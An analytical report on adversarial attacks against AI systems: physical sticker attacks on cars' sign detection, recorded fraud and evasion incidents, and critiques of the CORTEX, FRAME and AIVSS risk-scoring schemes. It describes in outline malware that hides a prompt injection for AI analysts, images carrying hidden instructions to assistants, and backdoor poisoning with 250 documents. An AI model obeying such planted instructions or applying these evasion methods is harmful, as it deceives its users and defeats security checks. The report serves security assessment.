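Wang and colleagues ran the largest test of whether laboratory attacks on traffic signs work on cars that people can buy. They chose the three published attacks that hide a sign from a car's camera and had already transferred between models in physical tests. Nobody had released the code, so they rebuilt each attack from its paper, used two open sign detectors to compute stickers, and put the stickers on a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. They drove four recent cars from top-selling US brands past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. Not every car reads both signs, so they had 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, and they tested each three times.

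In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. The other two worked every time, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks' designers tested them on models other than the ones used to compute them. The published rates also didn't predict which attacks would work. One of the two successful attacks had a published rate of only 18.9%, while an attack with a published rate of 89.8% fooled none of the cars.

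Three runs are too few to measure any one combination well. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three runs about 5% of the time. The overall result is much more reliable, since 84 of the 90 runs failed.

Wang and colleagues think the main reason may be a design they call spatial memorisation, in which the car stores a recognised sign and its position until it has driven past. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove on. Three of the four cars still acted as though the sign were there. A sticker that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. If there are ten such moments and the sticker works 90% of the time at each, independently, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Spatial memorisation also helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that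 isn't there, because the fake sign has to succeed only once. If it fools the car 10% of the time at each of the ten moments, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for this memory, the success rates of some attacks dropped from a published 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with the model's weights. But memory can't explain every failed attack on the road, because the one car without it resisted all six stickers tried on it, and the car the researchers fooled did have it. The commercial models may differ too much from the open detectors. The low speed may also have worked against the attacker by giving the car more time to recognise the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but under 5 seconds at 25 mph.

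Other driving research also finds that an attack on a model doesn't always affect the whole car, so testing only the model can exaggerate the danger. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the full driving system, which also tracks objects and plans a route. But complete systems aren't necessarily safe. The paper also cites patches on the road surface that made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react.

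### Hostile use on record

MITRE labels five of the 17 evasion cases in PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS as incidents and the other 12 as exercises, which are tests by researchers or companies. The table lists the five incidents and one case from 2026.

| Case | What the attacker did | Gradients? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax platform, from 2018 | Animated stolen photographs and fed the video in through a hijacked phone camera | None reported | Fake invoices worth about $76 million |
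| ID.me identity checks, 2020–21 | Wore the same wig in a forged licence photo and a selfie | No | At least $3.4 million in false benefit claims |
| Phishing-site detector, 2022 | Altered brand logos by hand | No | Fooled one model, but other parts of the system flagged the sites |
| ProKYC, 2024 | Sold criminals a tool that makes fake identity documents and selfie videos | None reported | Helps criminals open fraudulent accounts |
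| Skynet malware, 2025 | Hid an instruction to AI analysts in the program | No | Didn't work on the models that researchers tested |
| Phishing emails, 2026 | Padded emails with hidden harmless text | None reported | More than a million emails |

The two largest frauds hardly involved a model error. The man in the wig matched the photo on his forged licence, and the tax platform recognised the faces it was shown. The weak points were the check on the licence and the link to the camera, so adversarial training would not have helped either system.

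The phishing emails are closer to the attacks that researchers study. According to the OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, Barracuda, a company that sells email security, found that attackers had used language models to produce the padding at scale. In 2004, Dalvi's simulated spammer got past a filter in much the same way, by adding words. The figure of a million is for emails that used the trick, and it doesn't show how many reached an inbox.

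Attackers have also begun to use prompt injection against AI systems that analyse malware, as the OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) describes. Liaghati's talk for MITRE, *MITRE ATLAS* (2025), included attacks on the computer systems that host AI, rather than on the models, among recent malicious cases.

### Why attackers choose easier methods

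Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They also got data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing sites. In July 2022, its detector could not confidently classify 9,000 pages, which went to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that were decades old. The ATLAS case of the altered logos is dated December 2022, the month their paper appeared, and probably concerns the same detector.

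Their explanation is that attackers want money or access and pick the method that gets it with the least money and effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team submitted first, so ranking by queries leaves out the human time an attack takes. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

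Commercial systems also give attackers less information than a bare model does. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that send many queries. An attacker trying to estimate gradients would have to get past those layers, and would then receive delayed feedback from the whole system rather than from one model.

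In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker strictly needed a change too small to see, and found no convincing case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Someone streaming a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with the result. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with.

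Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers face limits. Malware has to run, and a person trying to get past both a face-recognition camera and a guard has to look normal. But these limits concern what the input must do or how suspicious it looks, and a norm measures neither. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, yet for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms. Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that a stop-sign classifier is an improvement if it resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

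A picture that carries hidden instructions to an AI assistant comes closer to needing subtlety than anything on their list, because the user may look at it before uploading it. But it only has to look like an ordinary picture, so the attacker can start from any image and doesn't need to keep each pixel within 8 levels of the original.

Raff and colleagues apply the same reasoning to companies and conclude that, for most, attacks are too unlikely to justify the cost and lost accuracy of a robust model. They consider evasion realistic with black-box or grey-box access but impractical with white-box access, because anyone with full knowledge of a company's model probably has easier ways to do harm. They still recommend robust models in some cases, such as for governments, banks, and products that attackers can take apart at home, as with Cylance.

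In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new search.

### Reasons to take gradient attacks seriously anyway

Gradient attacks show what a determined attacker could do, which may go beyond what attackers have done in past incidents. A model that fails when each pixel changes by at most 8/255 has a weakness that less restricted attackers could also use, since they can make small changes too. Passing this test is little evidence that the model resists stickers or cropped video.

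How much such attacks matter depends on whether the attacker can avoid the model. Someone can knock down a stop sign however robust the classifier is, but anyone who wants to post a prohibited picture has to get it past the filter. Nie and colleagues got most of their prohibited pictures past GPT-5.5 with changes that would leave the content clear to viewers. Cropping might sometimes work too, but a company can train its filter on cropped pictures more easily than on every possible perturbation.

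Raff and colleagues also expect that if a company improves its ordinary security and its models but neglects robustness, adversarial attacks will eventually become the attacker's lowest-effort option.

Gradient attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing. The victim sees only the finished input, which doesn't reveal how the attacker made it, and a picture with a perturbation of a few levels looks normal. The phishing study examined 9,000 pages that the detector was unsure about. A competent gradient attack aims to make the detector confidently judge a page harmless, so the study would have missed a successful one. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides with the question of whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer "We cannot prove it (yet)."

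Such attacks are also getting easier. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) lists free toolkits, including CleverHans and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, that contain dozens of ready-made attacks. Anyone can use them on a model with published weights, which weakens Raff's assumption that white-box attackers are rare. Raff and colleagues also rate poisoning as unrealistic, partly because an attacker who has to alter a lot of data could use that effort better elsewhere. But Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor.

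AI agents can also do much of the work. Sophos (2026), a security company, investigated a criminal who used agents to develop more than 70 evasion techniques, testing and improving each version. The agents cut weeks of manual work to days, and the criminal later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data. The techniques weren't new, and Sophos doesn't mention gradients. The case suggests that automated trial and error may improve faster than gradient attacks spread, which would make attackers more dangerous even if they don't use gradients.

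### What incident counts miss and what they inflate

Companies have little reason to announce that someone fooled their model, and a database can list only reported attacks. By 2025, ATLAS had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020, according to Trend Micro, a security company that had just contributed one. MITRE's early *Case Studies Page* says MITRE chose cases to cover a range of attacks, attackers and uses, so the collection was never meant to be a representative sample.

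Growth in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue is hard to interpret. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped add more than 20 case studies and expanded coverage of agents and language models. The increase in entries on those subjects may reflect what the contributors chose to examine as much as what attackers were doing.

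Loose labels make such attacks look more common than they are. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, files the Shanghai tax fraud under "Adversarial Example", although the criminals replaced the camera feed with a video. MITRE's fact sheet calls the same case an adversarial attack with losses of over $77 million. But South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* puts the value of the fake invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), which isn't necessarily what anyone lost. Erukude and colleagues list image classification errors and evasion in connected vehicles under "Real-World Incidents" but name no attack by a criminal.

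A total such as CORTEX's 17 incidents therefore depends heavily on what the counter includes. Of the five ATLAS evasion cases that MITRE labels incidents, only the altered logos clearly made a model misclassify an input it would otherwise have recognised, and the rest of the system still caught those sites. These collections also don't record how many attacks failed or how many systems were exposed, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a system in use is attacked.

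## Why does CORTEX rate this susceptibility as high?

CORTEX gives susceptibility to adversarial inputs one of its highest ratings for technical exposure, up to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. But technical exposure makes up only a tenth of the total score. A general chatbot scores 0.653 in total for adversarial input attacks, which counts as Moderate. The same attacks on a medical or face-recognition system score High, mostly because of what those systems do.

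CORTEX stands for Composite Overlay for Risk Tiering and Exposure. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) designed it because AI laws and standards set out broad categories and duties but don't provide a way to calculate which technical weakness to fix first. An engineer can't learn from the EU AI Act, for example, whether a chatbot that invents facts is a bigger risk than a recommender system whose accuracy is drifting. They wanted numerical scores for AI like those software security already has for individual flaws.

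### How the score works

Muhammad and colleagues sorted more than 1,200 reports from the AI Incident Database into 29 groups of vulnerability, such as prompt injection, leaks of personal data and discriminatory outcomes. One group, Adversarial Input Attacks, covers FGSM, patches, invisible noise, audio triggers and adversarial rewriting of text. Each group gets a likelihood L from 0 to 5, based on how its number of incidents ranks against the others, and an impact I from 0 to 5, based on how severe the harm tends to be. A formula combines the two:

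U = 1 − exp(−k·L·I/25)

The constant k is 3 by default. The printed formula leaves out the 25, which is the largest possible value of L·I, but the published scores only come out right with it. The total is then a weighted sum of U and five modifiers, each between 0 and 1:

Score = 0.35·U + 0.15·C + 0.15·G + 0.10·T + 0.10·E + 0.15·R

| Part | Weight | What it rates | Value for a general chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
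| U | 0.35 | Likelihood and impact of the vulnerability | Differs by group |
| C, context | 0.15 | Sensitivity of the setting, such as work with children or patients | 0.70 |
| G, governance | 0.15 | How much regulation and oversight applies | 0.75 |
| T, technical surface | 0.10 | Technical exposure and instability | 0.60 |
| E, environment | 0.10 | How public and widespread the system is | 0.70 |
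| R, residual risk | 0.15 | Risk left over after safeguards | 0.60 |

A total of 0.85 or more is Critical, 0.70 to 0.84 is High, 0.50 to 0.69 is Moderate, 0.30 to 0.49 is Low, and anything less is Minimal.

Adversarial input attacks have a likelihood of L = 2, based on 17 incidents, and an impact of 4. This gives U = 1 − exp(−3 × 8/25) = 0.617, which contributes 0.216 to the total. The chatbot's five modifiers add 0.4375, for a total of 0.653. This ties the group with two others for 17th place out of 29. Discriminatory outcomes rank first with 0.770.

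Muhammad and colleagues used the chatbot's T of 0.60 for all 29 groups, so the high band for adversarial inputs does not affect the published score. Using that band would change little, since a T of 0.95 raises the total to only 0.688 and a T of 1 raises it to 0.693. Under the default weights, no value of T can make adversarial inputs a High risk for a general chatbot.

CORTEX splits trigger attacks between groups. Its catalogue of more than 120 vulnerabilities lists backdoored training data under Training Data Poisoning, which has 31 incidents and scores 0.756 (High). Backdoored model files fall under a supply-chain group that scores 0.682. A patch found by searching an untampered model scores lower than one planted through the training data, although the two look alike in use.

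### Likely reasons for the high technical band

The table of values for T gives "Adversarial Input Vectors" two bands, 0.80–0.90 and 0.85–0.95, and a one-line note: "Susceptibility to FGSM/PGD/trigger perturbations at scale". Muhammad and colleagues don't explain the entry further, but one can infer from their general criteria for T why adversarial inputs would rate so high.

In CORTEX, T has four components: bias, decisions that nobody can trace or explain, drift or poor generalisation, and threats to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A vulnerability that involves several of these scores about 0.80, and one confined to a single narrow area scores about 0.50. Adversarial inputs plausibly involve three. They damage the model's integrity by making it give wrong answers. They expose poor generalisation, because a model that labels one photograph correctly gets a nearly identical one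 wrong. They are also hard to trace, because the change looks like noise even to people who notice it.

Something else must lift the band above 0.80, most likely the words "at scale". A universal trigger works on many inputs, and a picture altered to fool open image encoders can fool several companies' models. Low effort may also count. The same table gives 0.70–0.80 to models that anyone can reach through a public API and to systems that take little effort to exploit. Both can apply to an adversarial input, but Muhammad and colleagues give no rule for adding entries together, so this part of the reconstruction is a guess.

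On this reading, T describes the weakness and L describes how often it has caused trouble, which is a sensible way to separate them. Good evidence supports the high T, at least for models that take images as input. Altered images fool recent commercial models most of the time, and the best defended CIFAR-10 classifier still misclassifies a quarter of its images under attack. The small number of known gradient attacks belongs in L, which is low.

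The band is harder to apply because Muhammad and colleagues name no budget, attack or success rate at which a model counts as susceptible. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with a robust accuracy near zero is susceptible, but one with a robust accuracy of 75% is too, to a lesser degree. Muhammad and colleagues also don't explain how to choose between the two overlapping bands. Several other entries in their tables have two bands, which may represent a milder and a more serious case. The choice hardly affects the total, because going from 0.80 to 0.95 adds only 0.015.

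The value for a general chatbot also conflicts with the table. Muhammad and colleagues justify T = 0.60 on the grounds that the chatbot is exposed through APIs and has had no hardening or red teaming, but in their table, exposure over a network scores at least 0.70. A chatbot that reads pictures and has had no hardening almost certainly belongs in the band for adversarial inputs. However, another of their tables limits T for general-purpose AI to between 0.5 and 0.8, so an assessor can use only the very bottom of that band.

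### The same attack on different systems

Muhammad and colleagues recommend modifier values for six types of system. The table applies them to adversarial input attacks, keeping L at 2 and I at 4. The last column shows each system's score for a vulnerability with a likelihood of zero.

| System | Score with its default T | Score with T = 0.95 | Tier | Score if L were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | 0.573 | 0.618 | Moderate | 0.358 |
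| General chatbot | 0.653 | 0.688 | Moderate | 0.438 |
| Essay grading | 0.718 | 0.743 | High | 0.503 |
| Recruitment | 0.746 | 0.766 | High | 0.530 |
| Diagnostic assistant in healthcare | 0.778 | 0.793 | High | 0.563 |
| Face recognition in public surveillance | 0.811 | 0.821 | High | 0.595 |

Moving from the chatbot to the diagnostic assistant adds 0.125 to the score. T accounts for 0.02 of that, and the rest comes from the sensitivity of the setting, regulation, public exposure and weaker safeguards. A wrong diagnosis can reasonably count for more than a wrong chatbot answer, but the modifiers add the same 0.125 to every vulnerability, including those that have nothing to do with attacks. As long as an assessor sets one group of modifiers per system, L and I alone determine the order of the 29 vulnerabilities, so it is the same for both systems.

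That makes CORTEX better at comparing systems than at choosing which weakness to fix first. It gives both an essay grader and a face-recognition system L = 2 for adversarial inputs, even though few plausible attackers would compute gradients to fool the essay grader and many people would want to fool the face-recognition system.

The impact rating doesn't change with the system either. Muhammad and colleagues reserve a 5 for harms such as physical injury, personal data leaks and regulatory breaches, and give security compromises a 4. A misread scan could injure a patient, which would justify a 5 for the diagnostic assistant and raise its score from 0.778 to 0.807. Another of their rules gives a 3, lower than the 4 they start from, to incidents that a separate MIT tracker flags as "High Severity".

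### What the 17 incidents can support

Muhammad and colleagues describe L as a percentile score in which the groups in the top quarter for incidents get 5. Seven of the 29 groups would then qualify, but only three have a 5. Ranking the groups from fewest incidents to most, multiplying each rank by 5/29 and rounding to the nearest whole number reproduces all 29 published values. Adversarial inputs rank 14th from the bottom, and 14 × 5/29 = 2.41, which rounds to 2. This method also explains why two of the three groups with 12 incidents get L = 1 and the other gets 2. They rank 7th, 8th and 9th, and the first two scores round to 1 while the third rounds to 2.

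Small differences in counting can therefore change the result. With 19 incidents instead of 17, adversarial inputs would rank at least 15th from the bottom and get L = 3. U would rise to 0.763 and the chatbot's total to 0.705, which is High. With 17 incidents, the total stays below High even if T is raised to its maximum. Databases already differ in what they label an adversarial example, as with the Shanghai tax fraud.

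It isn't clear what the 17 incidents are. Apruzzese and colleagues had found no adversarial examples in the same database a few years earlier, so the group probably includes cruder tricks, newer cases or both. Muhammad and colleagues refer readers to the public databases and state that they generated no new datasets, so there is no list of incidents by group to check. They write that they assigned each of the more than 1,200 incidents to a group, but the counts for the 29 groups add up to 624. The method doesn't explain what happened to the other half, and if the missing incidents are spread differently across the groups, the ranks could change.

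They also did the sorting by hand without reporting whether a second person would have sorted the same way. A later project, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), checked for this kind of agreement when it coded 1,901 incidents into 24 types of risk. Its two coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 to 0.90, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The figure doesn't transfer to CORTEX, which uses different categories, but it suggests that careful coders can agree on broad types of risk. It doesn't show whether they would agree on which incidents involved an adversarial input.

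Even a perfect count would not measure the chance of an attack, because L reflects a group's position among the 29. If reports of every kind doubled, no score would change. If reports of chatbot mistakes rose sharply while attacks on image classifiers stayed the same, adversarial inputs could fall in the ranking without becoming any rarer. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that incident databases suffer from underreporting and overrepresent some regions and sectors. Underreporting is a particular problem for adversarial inputs because a successful perturbation is hard to see.

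### Weights, curve and floor

The weights are judgements. Muhammad and colleagues describe them as a balanced default for public systems that aren't safety-critical, and they let organisations choose others. They leave preset alternatives, such as a set for healthcare, to future work. For adversarial inputs, the choice of weights can decide the tier. Suppose a bank moves 0.10 of weight from U to T, so that U counts 0.25 and T counts 0.20, and scores T at 0.95. The chatbot's total becomes 0.722, which is High. If T's score stays at 0.60, the new weights give 0.652, almost the same as the original total.

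Raising the constant k can have the same effect. Muhammad and colleagues suggest values of 4 to 5 for organisations that want to be more cautious. At k = 5, adversarial inputs score 0.717 on the chatbot with T unchanged. At k = 4 they score 0.690, and an assessor who also takes T from the adversarial-input band gets at least 0.710.

The curve rises steeply among small risks and flattens among large ones. Raising L·I from 2 to 8 adds 0.404 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041. This contradicts Muhammad and colleagues' statement that the curve makes combinations of high likelihood and high impact escalate disproportionately.

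The modifiers also set a minimum score, adding 0.4375 to the chatbot's total whatever the vulnerability. Two groups, misleading interface design and feedback-loop abuse, therefore score 0.438 on the chatbot despite a likelihood of zero. The chatbot's highest possible score is 0.770, so all 29 groups fall within a third of the scale. No vulnerability of a general chatbot can be Critical, and none of the six types of system can produce a Minimal score. On the diagnostic assistant, a vulnerability with zero likelihood would be a Moderate risk. Multiplying U by the modifiers, instead of adding them, would let the total fall to zero with the likelihood.

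Two of the modifiers also behave oddly:

- G goes up with oversight. A company whose AI processes pass external audits gets 0.85–1.00, while one with documented, repeatable processes gets 0.75–0.90. Better governance therefore raises the risk score. The modifier makes more sense when it reflects the legal category of the system, since regulators put the most dangerous uses in the strictest category.
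- R should go up when safeguards are missing, and in the formula it does. But in discussing their simulations, Muhammad and colleagues write that lowering R from 0.60 to 0.55 raised one group's score by 0.02 to 0.03. By their own formula, that change lowers the score by 0.0075.

Those simulations are meant to show how uncertain each score is. The program draws L, I and the modifiers at random from ranges around their chosen values, computes the total, and repeats this 1,000 times. Muhammad and colleagues ran them for the five highest-scoring groups and five of the lowest-scoring ones, which did not include adversarial inputs. With the same settings, the score for adversarial inputs on a chatbot would have a standard deviation of about 0.014, and nine draws in ten would fall below about 0.67.

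Such a result would make the Moderate rating look much more secure than it is. The draws vary L by 10% either way, so an L of 2 ranges from 1.8 to 2.2 and never reaches the 3 that two more incidents would produce. They vary T with a standard deviation of 0.05, so 0.95 is seven standard deviations from the chatbot's 0.60, although both values come from the same paper. The groups for missing audit trails and for failures to pass decisions to a human also have identical inputs, but their reported standard deviations differ without explanation, at 0.0113 and 0.0150. With 1,000 draws each, chance alone would typically produce a gap about a tenth as large.

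### Do the ATLAS references check out?

CORTEX cites outside frameworks for its categories. For adversarial inputs, it cites T1104 from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, but that identifier belongs to ATT&CK, MITRE's separate catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. Technique identifiers in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) begin with "AML.T", and ATLAS includes ATT&CK numbers only as cross-references. In ATT&CK, T1104 is *Multi-Stage Channels*, which describes attackers who control infected computers through several successive connections and is unrelated to altered inputs.

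The correct ATLAS entry is MITRE's *Craft Adversarial Data*, AML.T0043. FGSM and PGD fall under one of its subtechniques, *White-Box Optimization*. Another, *Insert Backdoor Trigger*, covers adding a trigger to the input of a model that someone has already poisoned. CORTEX's ATLAS column doesn't use the ATLAS identifier format in any row.

The wrong identifiers don't affect any score, because no number in CORTEX depends on them. They do weaken the claim that CORTEX maps reliably onto other frameworks, which Muhammad and colleagues present as one of its strengths. The T bands can't come from ATLAS, although the table lists it as their source. Muhammad and colleagues cite an earlier paper's view that ATLAS describes threats without ranking or scoring them. The range of 0.80 to 0.95 is therefore their own estimate.

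### How its designers have used it since

The clearest use of CORTEX so far is in *Audit-as-code* by Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan (2026), two of whom also co-wrote CORTEX. The paper describes software that checks an AI system before each release and decides whether it may go live, using the CORTEX formula with k = 3 and the same tier boundaries. They tested it on 1,000 synthetic scenarios, of which 409 passed, and on five real models.

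In a weighted sum, good marks in some areas can hide a serious flaw in another. The new paper addresses this with blockers, which are flaws that stop a release whatever the average is. They include a leak of sensitive personal data, a gap of more than 0.10 between groups of people on a fairness measure, and a residual risk above 0.25. Meta's Llama 3 failed at first because it leaked personal data and had a residual risk of 0.30. It passed after the researchers added filters and guardrails, which reduced the risk to 0.20. The paper describes its weights and thresholds as policy choices that each organisation has to justify.

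A limit of 0.25 is hard to reconcile with CORTEX, whose default residual risk ranges from 0.50 for an internal research model to 0.85 for public face recognition. If both papers use the same scale, the software would block all six of CORTEX's system types.

Adversarial inputs can trigger a blocker only through residual risk, which is supposed to reflect red teaming. One of the five real models, a ResNet-50 image classifier for CIFAR-10, passed with a residual risk of 0.00. FGSM and PGD were built to fool this kind of model. Such classifiers fail almost completely under PGD unless they have special protection, so the score probably doesn't reflect that kind of attack. The listed evidence includes a red-team test for Llama 3 but not for the image classifier.

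## Do other scoring systems agree?

Other scoring systems do not agree. CORTEX scores adversarial input attacks on a general chatbot at 0.653 out of 1, which is Moderate. Three other systems rate the same weakness anywhere from zero to Critical.

The results differ mainly because the designers chose different evidence. CORTEX uses counts of reported incidents, FRAME uses the attacker's access and the success rates in research papers, STRIDE-AI uses the availability of attack tools, and AIVSS adds points for what an AI agent can do. For FGSM and PGD, these measures suggest different levels of risk, because reported incidents are rare but published success rates are high and the tools are free.

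### FRAME: access and published success rates

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, describe a program for companies that run AI systems but employ no specialists in adversarial attacks. Someone who knows the system answers 33 questions with one attacker in mind, such as a customer or an employee. The questions cover the type of model, what the attacker can see and change, and how bad various failures would be. The program then scores dozens of attacks from 0 to 10 and ranks them:

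Score = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact

To score feasibility, the program first multiplies answers that range from 0 to 1. If the attacker sees only the model's decisions, the answers cover how easily they can submit inputs, what feedback they get, how well the system checks its inputs, and whether people designed its features by hand. Answers of 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 give a product of 0.2. The program then takes the logarithm and rescales it so that the easiest attack on that system gets 1 and the hardest gets 0.

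The rescaling makes the scores relative. The easiest attack gets a feasibility of 1 whether its product is 0.2 or 0.9, so two systems with very different protection can have the same top score. The scores also depend on a constant that the program adds to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If the easiest attack has a product of 0.5, another has 0.05 and a third is impossible, the middle attack gets 0.63 when the constant is 0.001 and 0.89 when it is one billionth. Shapira and colleagues say only that the constant is small.

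Some attacks score zero regardless of their product. White-box attacks score zero unless the attacker has complete knowledge of the model or full access to its workings, and attacks that need the model's output scores do so if the system never reveals them. Both kinds therefore score zero for an attacker who sees only final decisions and doesn't know the weights, but transfer attacks and decision-based attacks remain on the list.

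PGD can therefore get two different scores on the same model. It scores zero when run directly on a closed commercial model, but keeps its score as a transfer attack if the attacker runs it on an open substitute and sends the resulting image to the closed model. This treatment of access is sensible because altered images made on open encoders have often fooled closed models.

### Where the success rates come from

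FRAME estimates each success rate from a database of attacks that ChatGPT extracted from papers published since 2010. If no record matches the system exactly, the program loosens the criteria and gives closer matches more weight. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 random records by hand and gave them an average accuracy of 0.8, though with so small a sample, the true average could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 0.9. They don't say whether the errors were in the success rates, which affect the scores directly, or in details such as the name of a dataset.

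Even accurate extraction would leave a bias, because researchers mostly publish attacks that work and mostly test them on models outside the full product. For the traffic-sign stickers that Wang and colleagues tested on commercial cars, using the published success rates would make the physical part of the score almost eight times too high.

### The review-ranking case

The most detailed example is a shopping site that uses a model to score customer reviews and shows the highest-scoring ones first. An attacker posing as a buyer can submit reviews. In the decision-based attack, they post variations of a review and see where each one ranks. In the transfer attack, they train a substitute model on public reviews and write reviews that it scores highly.

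Shapira and colleagues then estimated the effect of adversarial retraining, using papers that measured attacks on retrained models.

| Attack on the review model | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-based evasion | 5.984 | 1.795 |
| Transfer evasion | 5.593 | 1.678 |
| Slowing the model down, guided by response times | 2.849 | 2.849 |
| Slowing the model down, using a substitute | 2.737 | 2.737 |
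| Copying the model | 2.682 | 2.682 |

The chart of the original top five contradicts the text. It gives 5.984 and 5.593 to the two slowdown attacks and puts evasion in fourth and fifth place. The attack names are in the same order as in the chart made after retraining, so someone probably copied them from there. The text, the later chart and the objectives printed beside the scores all support the version in the table.

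FRAME lowers the score too much after retraining. It multiplies the old score by the new success rate, 30% in this case, but the old score already includes the old success rate. Even a defence that changed nothing would therefore lower the score. The new rate should replace the old one. If the old rate was 74.8%, as some evidence below suggests, the decision-based attack's score would fall to 2.40 instead of 1.795. The attack would still rank below the slowdown and copying attacks, so here the mistake exaggerates the benefit of retraining but doesn't change the main conclusion.

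### An impact formula that runs backwards

Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with the severity of the harm and with the number of harms. The printed formula does the opposite:

I = (1 − severity of harm 1) × (1 − severity of harm 2) × …

A harm with a severity of 0.2 gets an impact of 0.8, while one with a severity of 0.9 gets only 0.1. Adding a second harm of severity 0.5 to the more severe one lowers its impact further, to 0.05. Subtracting the whole product from 1 fixes both problems, giving impacts of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. The formula that combines digital and physical attacks already has this form, so the printed version probably omits the "1 −" by mistake.

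The published results suggest that the software uses the corrected version. Decision-based evasion scored 7.48 on an email malware filter. Feasibility and success rate can't exceed 1, so the impact must have been at least 0.748. Under the printed formula, the severity would then be at most 0.252, but the filter's owners called the attack one of the most critical threats they faced.

The same attack scored 7.48 on a model that ranks product photos. On the review model and a product-search model it scored 5.984, exactly 80% of 7.48. The simplest explanation is that feasibility times success rate was 0.748 on all four systems, and impact was 1 for two of them and 0.8 for the other two. If so, FRAME used practically the same success rate for emails, photos and product descriptions, which suggests a broad average over the literature rather than a separate estimate for each system.

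### How far the six tests support FRAME

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems that companies already use. Besides the four above, they scored a program that steers mobile network traffic and one that directs satellite beams. Developers and researchers who work with each system agreed with FRAME's top-ranked threats for it. Three specialists in adversarial attacks gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy.

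That is evidence that the rankings look reasonable to informed people, but it doesn't show that they are right:

- **The judges saw the answer first.** The specialists read FRAME's ranking and then rated it. They weren't asked to rank the threats themselves, which would have been a harder test.
- **Nobody worked independently.** The three specialists agreed on their ratings as a group, so there is no measure of how much they would have differed. The owners were judging results based on their own questionnaire answers.
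- **A fixed list might do as well.** Decision-based evasion came first for five of the six systems. Anyone who always put it first would have matched FRAME's top choice almost every time.
- **Nobody ran the attacks.** A ranking can please experts and still put an attack that fails above one that works.

The specialists found one gap in the questionnaire, which doesn't ask how many queries the attacker can make. Black-box attacks can need anywhere from under a thousand queries to millions, and FRAME could rate both extremes as equally feasible.

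The backdoor results show why it is useful to score each system separately. A backdoor planted through training data scored 7.0 on the network traffic program and ranked first, because the program retrains on traffic that the attacker's devices can send. A similar attack scored 1.502 on the product-search model. CORTEX, by contrast, gives training data poisoning the same likelihood and impact on every system.

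### AIVSS: extra points for what an agent can do

Security teams usually rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score depends on how an attacker can reach a flaw, how hard the attack is, and what damage it does to confidentiality, integrity and availability. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free software security guidance, adapted CVSS for AI agents. It released version 0.8 of the adapted system, AIVSS, in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

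The idea is that the same flaw does more damage in a system that can act. An assessor starts with the CVSS score and gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors:

- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- taking instructions in ordinary language
- using information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- decisions that are hard to trace
- long-term memory
- changing its identity or permissions
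- working with other agents
- changing its own code or prompts

The sum of the factors determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the agent fills:

AIVSS = [base + (10 − base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat] × mitigation

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if working attack code exists and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

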